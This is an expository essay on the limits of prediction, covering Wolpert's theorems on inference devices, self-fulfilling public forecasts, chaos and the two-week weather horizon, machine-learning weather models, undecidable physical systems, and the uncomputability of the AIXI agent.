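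Now let Γ be any feature of the universe that can take at least two values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is some setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Loosely, for each value, there must be a way to ask about it that guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. The version below uses weather in place of his numbers.

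| History | Question (X) | Answer (Y) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

This device infers the sky, because its answer is right in every history where it faces either question. But it faces "Will it be clear?" only in histories where the sky is cloudy, so it could always answer "no" to that question without looking at anything. Wolpert deliberately set the standard this low, because a device that can't meet it for some feature can't predict that feature in any richer sense either. The definition doesn't require the answer to come before the event, so it also covers observation, memory and control.

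No device can infer its own answer, Y. Suppose one could, and take Γ to be Y. Since −1 is one of Y's values, there would have to be a setup for the question "Is your answer −1?". In every history with that setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 exactly when Y(u) is −1, which is impossible. Wolpert calls this result the first Laplace's demon theorem. Like Turing's halting proof, the proof requires an answer to contradict itself, but it doesn't involve programs or computation.

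Wolpert expresses the device's answer as a fact about the future. He supposes that the device is asked a question at ten o'clock and answers at eleven. Consider all the states of the universe in which it is answering "yes" at eleven. By noon, the laws of physics will have turned these into a new set of states. The question put to the device is whether the universe will be outside this new set at noon. If the device answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

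A second demon might be able to infer what the first can't. But a team of demons, with an overseer that picks the right one for each question, is itself a single device with its own answer, so the theorem applies to the team too.

By Wolpert's second theorem, no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices, A and B, are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so that asking A something never limits what B can be asked. If B could infer A's answer, some question to B would guarantee that B's answer matched A's. If A could infer B's answer, some question to A would guarantee that A's answer was the opposite of B's. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a history in which both face those questions, and their answers would have to be both the same and different. So in any group of distinguishable devices, at most one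 can infer all the others, and even that one can't infer itself.

These proofs assume almost nothing about physics. They hold even in a finite, classical universe with no chaos or quantum effects. They also hold for devices that can solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light, so no discovery in physics or advance in computing could get around them.

But the theorems rule out very little. For each device, the first theorem gives one feature that the device can't infer, and that feature may be as trivial as the device's own answer to a trick question. A machine could forecast every storm, election and comet for the next thousand years without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't identify anything that no device can infer. Wolpert wrote in 2007 that the results show Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense", and even this depends on interpreting Laplace's intelligence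 as part of the world it predicts.

The failures matter when a forecast affects the thing it is about. An astronomer's calculations move matter, which exerts a tiny pull on Jupiter, but Rummens and Cuypers note that anyone predicting the planet's orbit can ignore this pull. Ismael makes the same point about forecasts of the tides in New Zealand and contrasts them with election forecasts, which influence who votes.

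### Outside the world, in secret or in odds

A predictor outside the universe can see that the predictor inside will press "red" and that the green bulb will light, so it forecasts "green". The lamp can't falsify this forecast, even with a computer attached to work it out, because the forecast always matches what the lamp will do, and the lamp can't do the opposite of what it does. Rummens and Cuypers use this to correct Scriven. Complete information about a deterministic world does imply what the stubborn person will choose, but an attempt to deduce the choice inside the world fails because the deduction is then a physical event that the person can copy. Laplace's demon is therefore still possible as an outside observer, but if it answered a question from anyone inside, the lamp could use the answer to falsify the forecast.

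Ismael gives another reason why nobody inside the world could take the demon's place. According to relativity, what happens here one second from now can depend on anything now within 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a second. Light from the edge of that region takes the whole second to get here, so a forecaster doesn't have all the data needed to guarantee a forecast until the event takes place. Everyday forecasts work because nothing decisive usually arrives from so far away in the meantime, but the forecaster assumes this and has not observed it.

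Instead of standing outside the world, a predictor could keep its forecast secret. If the lamp lights its green bulb when nobody presses a button, a predictor that seals the word "green" in an envelope is right. Secrecy works less well against people, because Scriven's evader can work out what is in the envelope, and a forecaster who acts on a forecast may reveal it. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record reveals that it expects another crash, and the driver may then take more care. For this reason Scriven advised forecasters with secret data about an opponent to save it until they had a great deal to gain. Secrecy also doesn't get around Wolpert's first theorem, because a device can't infer its own answer even if nobody else sees it.

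A forecaster might also give odds instead of a definite answer. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Scriven thought an evader could falsify odds too. If the forecast is that they will choose from the first half of a list r per cent of the time, they can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. (That fails when r is 50, but then they can choose from the first half every time.)

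In another version, the lamp has a dial instead of buttons, and the predictor uses it to give the chance of red. The lamp lights red if the dial is below 50 per cent and green otherwise. A predictor that always chooses 50 will see only green. One that alternates between 49 and 51 will see red and green alternate. Neither forecast is calibrated by itself, since red follows every 49 and green follows every 51. Together, though, the forecasts average 50 per cent, and half the flashes are red. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, use a weak form of calibration, which in effect pools nearby forecasts like this, to make public predictions for players who choose their moves in response. The alternating forecasts are calibrated in this weak sense, but anyone who took them at face value would learn almost nothing about the next flash.

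### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

The lamp has only two states, so crossed wires are enough to make both announcements false. A share of the vote can move by small amounts, so a public forecast of it can sometimes allow for its own effect. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for market prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it for election polls the same year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sums up their result. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecaster needs a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. One exists if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and stays within bounds.

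Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like an underdog, so the candidate loses 0.4 percentage points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 per cent would bring the vote down to 56. A forecast of 56 would also be wrong, because the vote would be 57.6. But a forecast of about 57.1 per cent would be correct.

Such a number must exist if the actual vote changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 per cent. At 0 the vote can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. For several quantities forecast at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used. Real votes come in whole numbers, so R moves in tiny steps and the forecast may be out by a vote or so.

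Scriven objected that the vote may jump when the forecast crosses 50 per cent. Suppose a candidate gets 55 per cent if the forecast says he won't win, but a tenth of the electorate deserts him if it says he will. Any forecast above 50 per cent then produces a vote of 45, and any other forecast produces 55, so no forecast is right. If only three per cent desert him, he still wins, and a forecast of 52 per cent comes true. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes continuity, but it shows that a pollster can't take continuity for granted in a close race.

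Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that a forecaster may never learn this. Scriven adds that the method depends on knowing something the voters don't, so a single rich opponent could spoil the forecast by repeating the poll and working out how voters would react. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, there may be no public forecast that is even statistically correct unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds however well behaved the economy is in other ways.

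More than one forecast may also be self-consistent. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one could not be. Ismael describes the extreme case, in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays will be true, so the machine can select one by its effects without losing accuracy. A trusted forecaster is in much the same position if announcing either a bank run or a calm day would make it happen, because the choice of announcement then decides which one occurs.

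## Chaos and undecidable motion

Chaos limits weather forecasts because small errors in the starting data grow until a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The time this takes is called the prediction horizon. A forecaster who announces rain cannot make the announcement false, because the weather does not react to forecasts.

### What better data buys

Let ε be the error in the starting data and λ the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. While the error is still small, its size after a time t is εe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast fails at the time T when εe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by ε and taking logarithms gives

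T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Suppose we know the position of a drifting buoy to within a kilometre, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is 500 kilometres out. Then e^(2λ) = 2, so λ is about 0.35 per day and T is about 18 days. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely, to within a metre, would add about twenty days and raise T to about 38, because a thousand is about ten doublings and each takes two days. Another thousandfold improvement, to within a millimetre, would add only another twenty. To forecast a year further than we could at the start, we would have to know the position to within about 10⁻⁵² metres, which is far smaller than an atom, at about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across.

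Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. A superintelligence could reduce ε by building better instruments or by getting more out of the same measurements, but λ depends on the sea and not on the forecaster. The formula still sets no final limit on T, which grows without bound as ε approaches zero. In a system like this, Laplace's demon is therefore the end point of a series of ever better forecasters, though each step takes far more effort than the last.

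### Lorenz's finite horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the best-known model of chaos in 1963. In that model, smaller starting errors always allow accurate predictions further ahead. In 1969 he proposed that this is not true of the atmosphere. Palmer (2024) explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. The motions affect one another, so an error in an eddy spreads to the cloud and eventually to the whole storm.

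Palmer imagines a forecaster with perfect observations and a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. The model treats the air inside each box as uniform, so it leaves out anything smaller than a box. Suppose its forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the largest of the missing errors, but the remaining ones are in smaller eddies and grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the halving buys only three and a half days. The next halving buys half of that, and so on, so the horizon can never exceed

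7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The table compares this with simple chaos, in which every halving buys the same amount of time.

| Number of halvings | Horizon in simple chaos (days) | Horizon in Palmer's example (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 28 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 77 | 13.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 14 |

Palmer chose a factor of one half to keep the arithmetic easy. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power of 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. The sum is then about 19 days, which is longer but still finite.

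A forecaster with no error could in principle predict arbitrarily far ahead, but as forecasters' errors shrink, their range approaches 14 days and never exceeds it. As with the long ellipsoids in Norton's test, the limit they approach differs from the value for the ideal case. Laplace's demon is therefore a misleading guide to what forecasters could achieve with very good data in this kind of system.

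Lorenz gave a calculation, not a proof about the real equations of air flow. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a mixture of large and small eddies that doesn't naturally fit that equation. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, found evidence for the effect in simulations and real forecasts, but only for errors well above the scale at which the stickiness of air smooths eddies away. Below that scale there are no smaller, faster eddies, so the series has to stop. They also describe the effect as intermittent. Forecasters can often predict when it will occur by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. If the runs quickly drift apart, the weather is in an unpredictable phase.

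### The two-week limit

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later simulations gave somewhat longer limits. In one, useful forecasts for the middle latitudes extended to about 15 days if starting errors fell to a tenth of today's. In finer models, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

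In 2026, Selz and Craig tested the limit in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* using ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of air flow. They ran sets of five forecasts from nearly identical starting states and reduced the differences between those states from today's uncertainty to a thousandth of it. The horizon lengthened as the formula predicts until the differences reached about a tenth of today's uncertainty. Below that, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as failed when the spread between runs reached a quarter of its maximum, so a higher threshold would give a longer horizon.

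Today's forecasters can therefore still gain a good deal from better data. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also concluded from simulations of two winter storms that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts before errors in the smallest eddies do.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind that was trained on decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared its forecasts with the actual weather. They used the errors to adjust each starting state slightly, then ran the model again, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the forecasts, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, and these forecasts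 remained useful for 27.5 days. They counted a forecast as useful if the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather was at least 0.6, a common standard.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to find the starting state. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that some starting states lead to good 30-day forecasts, which they think would be surprising if Lorenz were right. But a starting state can also produce a good forecast by cancelling out GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments do look like corrections to the original data. On average they strengthened air circulation in the tropics, which other evidence suggests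 the data understated.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings to fit the known weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting states. So you can't tell from a close fit whether the data or the model was at fault. They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The improvement from adjusting the starting state alone then fell to 31 per cent for GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 per cent for Pangu-Weather. They now say their earlier reading of the 30-day result is less certain because of possible overfitting, in which adjustments fit one stretch of weather without correcting anything real.

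### Do machine-learning models miss the butterfly effect?

A model in which small errors grow too slowly would make the weather look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six machine-learning models for this problem by giving them starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In the most detailed ICON run, a measure of the difference between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the six models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, showed no burst of growth, and their prediction horizons kept lengthening as the starting errors shrank. GraphCast showed a burst, but it came from numerical noise. In two other models, the burst disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

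Selz and Craig blame the training data, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences they tested. They trust conventional models more on this question. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the missing burst may not be a defect, because errors in small eddies may have little effect on large weather patterns.

The most informative experiments on this dispute are in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026). They used a simplified system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no burst. Networks of the same design that learned from all the variables at short intervals showed a burst, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The researchers then ran the official versions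 of Pangu-Weather. The version that steps forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no burst. The version that steps forward an hour at a time showed something like a burst and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

They conclude that machine-learning models forecast well partly because their data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions without picking up their rapid errors. This also helps explain how a network they trained to run backwards recovered the weather of the previous 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward-running version. Laplace expected his intelligence to know the past as well as the future, but the equations of air flow are nearly useless for recovering the past. Friction normally smooths out small differences, so reversing it makes them grow explosively.

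*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a test suggesting that GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, also underestimates error growth at the largest and smallest scales. Since these models seem to lack rapid error growth whether or not the atmosphere has it, their long hindcasts are weak evidence against Lorenz. The conventional simulations still suggest a limit of roughly two to three weeks, about twice Pangu-Weather's current range.

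### Low ceilings and ways around them

If that is right, even a superintelligence might only double the range of day-to-day weather forecasts. In Heninger and Johnson's terms, the task has a low ceiling. Nothing could beat people by much at noughts and crosses, because the game is so easy, or at some forecasts, because nothing could do them well. Heninger and Johnson add that no instrument can eliminate all measurement error, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can magnify it until it affects large-scale motion.

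Heninger and Johnson make this claim only about some tasks and expect that performance on many others could far exceed that of humans. A superintelligence might also be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains in March, but this fails in systems whose statistics change unpredictably. They extend the argument, more tentatively, to human brains.

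They also argue that without better predictions to plan with, intelligence becomes "much less useful". This is the weakest step, because a planner often has alternatives to prediction. People built roofs long before they could forecast the weather. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, rather than working out its path for the whole game. A capable planner would look for plans that work whatever the unpredictable parts of the world do.

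The horizon formula shows why control can be easier than prediction. A controller who measures and corrects a system at regular intervals needs T to be longer than one interval, however long the whole task lasts. If errors double every two days, they grow by about 40 per cent between daily corrections, and a controller who can remove that much each day can continue for years. The sensitivity that ruins forecasts also means that control takes less effort, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later.

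To control a system, though, a planner has to keep observing and adjusting it, and has to know what each adjustment will do. Nobody can yet steer a hurricane, and a system left alone soon drifts from its intended course. Other people can also intervene, and they may need less skill to cancel a small change than the planner needed to design it. A tight limit on forecasting therefore matters most to a planner who has to commit to a plan in advance, and much less to one who can watch and respond.

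### A bouncing ball that computes

The demon has perfect data, so none of this would limit its predictions. But in 1990 Cris Moore, then a graduate student at Cornell University, designed an imaginary machine whose future no program can fully work out even from perfect data. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* compares it to a pinball machine. A single ball bounces among fixed bumpers in a box, and Moore showed how to arrange the bumpers so that the ball's motion simulates any Turing machine.

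The ball's position stands for the tape. Suppose the tape reads 0 1 1 **0** 1 1 0, with the head on the 0 in bold. We can store it in two numbers, x and y. For y, we write the symbol under the head and then the symbols to its right as decimal digits, which gives 0.0110. For x, we write the symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, which gives 0.110. A longer tape needs more digits. Together, x and y mark the point on the floor of the box where the ball starts.

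To read the tape, the machine has to respond to the first decimal of y. Balls for which that decimal is 0 are in a different strip of the floor from balls for which it is 1, so they can hit different bumpers. The bumpers write by moving the ball sideways. Moving it by a tenth changes the 0 to a 1 and turns y into 0.1110.

If the rules then move the head one square to the right, the 1 it has just written is on its left, so that symbol moves from the front of y to the front of x. The ball's coordinates become y = 0.110 and x = 0.1110. The bumpers have multiplied y by ten and dropped the whole number, then added the dropped 1 to x and divided by ten. Bumpers that curve one way multiply by spreading paths apart, and those that curve the other way divide by squeezing paths together. The table of rules is finite, so a finite set of bumpers is enough, with a separate patch of floor for each of the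 machine's internal states.

The ball leaves the box if the Turing machine halts, and bounces around inside forever if the machine never halts. A program that could tell whether the ball will ever come out, for every arrangement of bumpers and every starting point, would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

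Anyone with exact data could still calculate where the ball will be after a million bounces. The only question they could not always answer is whether it will *ever* come out. A demon could know this in every case without contradiction, but it would need powers that no computer has.

Multiplying by ten also makes the system chaotic. An error in the fiftieth decimal of y moves up one place each time the head moves right. After 49 such moves it reaches the first decimal, and the machine may misread its tape. Moore's ball therefore needs infinitely many correct decimals to simulate the machine.

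### Materials and fluids

Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result about materials in 2015. A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest energy state. Some materials have no gap, because the slightest energy is enough. The three researchers designed an imaginary material, an endless flat grid of quantum particles, that can hold every step of a Turing machine's computation at once in a quantum combination of states. The material has a gap if the computation halts and none if it runs for ever. So no general method can tell from a complete description of a material's particles whether it has a gap, though physicists may still be able to find the answer for a particular material, such as copper.

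In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a fluid flow that simulates a Turing machine. Like Moore, they started with a point that jumps around a plane as the machine runs. They then turned the jumps into a smooth flow through a curved three-dimensional space. A particle carried by this flow reaches a particular region if and only if the machine halts.

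Their fluid follows simpler equations than the Navier–Stokes equations, which scientists use for real air and water. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in a finite time. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The fluid's speed becomes infinite at the singularity. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this is impossible in nature.

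Once a singularity forms, the equations no longer have a smooth solution, so even a forecaster with perfect data and unlimited computing power could not use them in the ordinary way to predict what happens next. The real fluid would keep flowing, but predicting its motion would require a different theory, perhaps one that follows molecules. The proof doesn't show that singularities form in the weather. It also leaves open whether Lorenz's finite horizon follows from the equations, though Palmer had described the two problems as related.

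### Does undecidability matter for finite things?

Moore's ball needs a position specified to infinitely many decimal places, and the 2015 material has to be infinitely large. Real objects have finitely many molecules, and every measurement has finite precision. Karl Svozil, a retired physicist, told Quanta Magazine that there is no such thing as perfect knowledge, "because you cannot touch it". Wolpert, whose theorems limit predictors inside the world, called the results profound but said that they have "no implications for humans". Moore thinks it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Physicists who agree with him point out that theories involving infinity are often the only usable ones. For example, climate scientists treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody could calculate what each molecule does.

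The physical limits of a real pinball machine support Svozil and Wolpert. Suppose the box is a metre wide and we can place the ball to within the width of an atom. Each coordinate then has ten decimals, so the ball's position can represent a tape of only twenty squares, which can be filled with 0s and 1s in about a million ways. With a hundred internal states, the machine has about a hundred million possible situations. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a situation and will loop forever. A laptop could simulate that many steps and determine whether the ball comes out.

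The laptop's own memory is finite too, so in principle the same method would tell us whether any program on it will ever stop. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible contents, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has many billions of bits. Turing's proof doesn't rule out a faster method for a finite machine, and programmers have faster methods for many particular programs. Still, Moore's view is more useful for a machine this large. Programmers reason about a laptop as if its memory were unlimited, because nobody could ever work through all its possible states.

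## AIXI, the best learner that no computer can run

AIXI is a more extreme idealization than a laptop with unlimited memory, because it also has unlimited time. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In a more accessible account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he points out that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial but would not tell anyone how to build a machine that drives a car, because nobody has defined that problem exactly. He offers AIXI as a definition.

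### Weighing programs by their length

AIXI learns by a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting the next symbol of any sequence. It starts with a reference machine, which is a Turing machine that can run every program. Suppose we write a program for it by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), or 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for a 20-bit one. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence x is the chance that a program written this way prints something that begins with x:

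ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with one term for every program p whose output begins with x

The "XI" in AIXI comes from the Greek letter ξ (xi). ξ assigns a fairly high value to a string of a million ones, because a short program prints it, and a tiny value to a typical string of a million random digits, because no program much shorter than the string prints it.

To predict the next digit, we discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and take a weighted vote among the rest. Suppose the data are 0s and 1s from a 1,000-bit program. Whenever the vote is wrong, we discard programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−1000), because we never discard the correct program, which has that weight. So the vote can be wrong at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends.

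### Choosing an action

In AIXI's case, the programs describe environments. Each one takes in the agent's actions and prints what the agent sees and the reward it gets. Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers, and only three programs could describe it. (Real programs would be much longer.)

| Program | Length | Weight | Lever A pays | Lever B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 50p | nothing |
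| Only B pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | nothing | 50p |
| B pays double | 4 bits | 1/16 | 50p | £1 |

Lever B is locked in the first round, so the agent pulls A and gets 50p. This rules out "Only B pays". The remaining weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent now gives "Only A pays" a probability of 80 per cent and "B pays double" 20 per cent.

Next it looks ahead. With n rounds left, pulling A every time earns 50n pence. If the agent tries B, there is an 80 per cent chance that it gets nothing and returns to A for the other n − 1 rounds, and a 20 per cent chance that it gets £1 in every round. On average, trying B earns

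0.8 × 50(n − 1) + 0.2 × 100n = 60n − 40 pence

With ten rounds left, trying B is worth 560p and sticking with A is worth 500p, so the agent tries B. With three rounds left, trying B is worth 140p and sticking with A is worth 150p, so it sticks with A. With four rounds left, both options are worth 200p.

AIXI does the same with every program that its reference machine can run. In round k of a life of m rounds, its choice is

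action = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), with one term for every program q that prints e₁ … eₘ when given a₁ … aₘ

Here a is an action, and e is everything the agent receives in one round, including the reward r. The subscripts number the rounds. W is the total weight of the programs that fit both the actual past and one imagined future, and the formula multiplies the rewards in that future by this weight. Each Σ(e) adds up the results for everything the agent might receive in a round, which it doesn't control, and each max(a) takes the result of its best action. "Argmax" picks out the action that gives the highest total. An agent with no last round also needs a discount, which makes later rewards count for less so that the sum stays finite.

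### Programs that never answer

To calculate W, we have to find the programs that fit the past, and the only general way to do so is to run them. Suppose the lever example also had a one-bit program, with a weight of 1/2, that has been running for a year without printing anything. If it eventually prints "50p", it will outweigh the other two survivors combined. If it never prints anything, it should add no weight. There is no general way to find out which will happen, since that would solve the halting problem. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add each one's weight once it prints the required output. The estimate of W then rises towards the true value, but we never know how much weight is left to add.

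*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is uncomputable whatever reference machine is chosen. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program and gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. The environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight from the start. As the zero rewards accumulate, AIXI learns to expect almost nothing from continuing as it is, until even a small chance of the maximum reward is worth more. It must then do something that AIXI would not do, which is a contradiction. The environment works like the lamp with crossed wires, except that here the proof shows only that the program cannot exist.

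### How close a program can get

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that an ordinary computer can approach it by revising its guesses. They think an ideal without this property would be "useless to guide practical research".

AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless life, lacks this property for at least some reference machines. Ties between actions are part of the reason. With four rounds left in the lever example, the two levers are equally good. But a program that approximates their values may put A at 199.9p and B at 200.1p, then reverse them, and keep switching for ever. Leike and Hutter proved that in some environments no method of revised guesses can reproduce an optimal agent that always breaks ties in favour of the same action.

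An agent willing to lose a penny can avoid this. It keeps its current choice unless the other lever looks better by more than half a penny, so it eventually stops switching. The acceptable loss can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, so the agent gives up very little.

The other part of the problem comes from programs that stop printing, which we can think of as worlds that end. Hutter's original definition of value counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one button pays £1 and then the world ends, while another pays 1p and the world continues for ever but pays nothing more. By that definition, the agent should take the penny. The definition also makes values harder to compute, because the agent has to know which worlds will last for ever.

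Leike and Hutter switch to a recursive definition, which counts each reward when it arrives and multiplies it by the chance of getting that far. The agent now takes the pound. Looking further ahead can only add to the running total, so a program can approach the true value step by step. If a small loss is acceptable, this definition gives a limit-computable version of AIXI for every reference machine, although nobody running it could tell whether it had run for long enough.

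### Versions that finish

Hutter's own remedy was AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep a program from winning by simply printing a huge number, AIXItl first searches every proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward.

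Each round takes about t × 2^l steps. The table uses a t of 1,000 and a computer speed of 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly that of a leading supercomputer.

| Longest program, l | Number of programs | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | a billionth of a second |
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 1 second |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 40 million years |
| 200 bits | 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10³⁷ years |

A hundred bits can hold about twelve letters of text. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. This search lets Hutter guarantee that AIXItl matches any program within the limits, judged by the reward that can be justified for each. But AIXItl ignores a good program if its merits take too long to prove.

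Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first version of AIXI that a computer could run in practice, described in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) and a longer journal paper in 2011. Their agent samples possible futures at random instead of going through them all, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It also considers only environments in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. With a memory of five bits, there are 458,330 ways to choose which recent bits matter, and a technique called context tree weighting averages over all of them by updating just six records per bit. The agent gave encouraging results in several small, uncertain environments. But unlike AIXI, it could not learn a rule that depended on something further back than its memory, however long it ran.

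AIXI and its relatives all keep a model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, which instead predicts its own future reward directly. It is the first agent without such a model proven to become nearly optimal in the long run in environments this general, provided that its starting hypotheses include the truth.

### Which reference machine?

More computing power would not remove AIXI's dependence on its reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. This hardly matters for prediction in the long run. If one machine can run a second machine's programs using a 1,000-bit interpreter, switching from the second to the first raises the limit on wrong guesses by at most 1,000.

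AIXI has no such protection, because it sees results only for the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates this with a "dogmatic prior". For any rule that a program could follow, such as "always pull A", there is a reference machine that gives 99 per cent of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it.

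Pulling A earns 50p a round. Pulling B can earn at most £1 a round, and the agent gives this a probability of only 1 per cent, so it values B at no more than a penny a round. It therefore never pulls B, even if B would pay £1. While the agent obeys the rule, everything it sees fits the punishing world as well as it fits the alternatives, so the agent continues to give that world a probability of 99 per cent. Showing the agent records of other players who pulled B and won would not help, because the punishing world can contain those records too.

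Such an agent may do worse than chance. If the dogma is a rule that guesses one bit in three correctly, AIXI may follow it forever, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right.

Whether AIXI counts as the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of reference machine. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. Leike and Hutter show that it can score almost the minimum if the machines differ. Even an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum if the test uses a particular reference machine.

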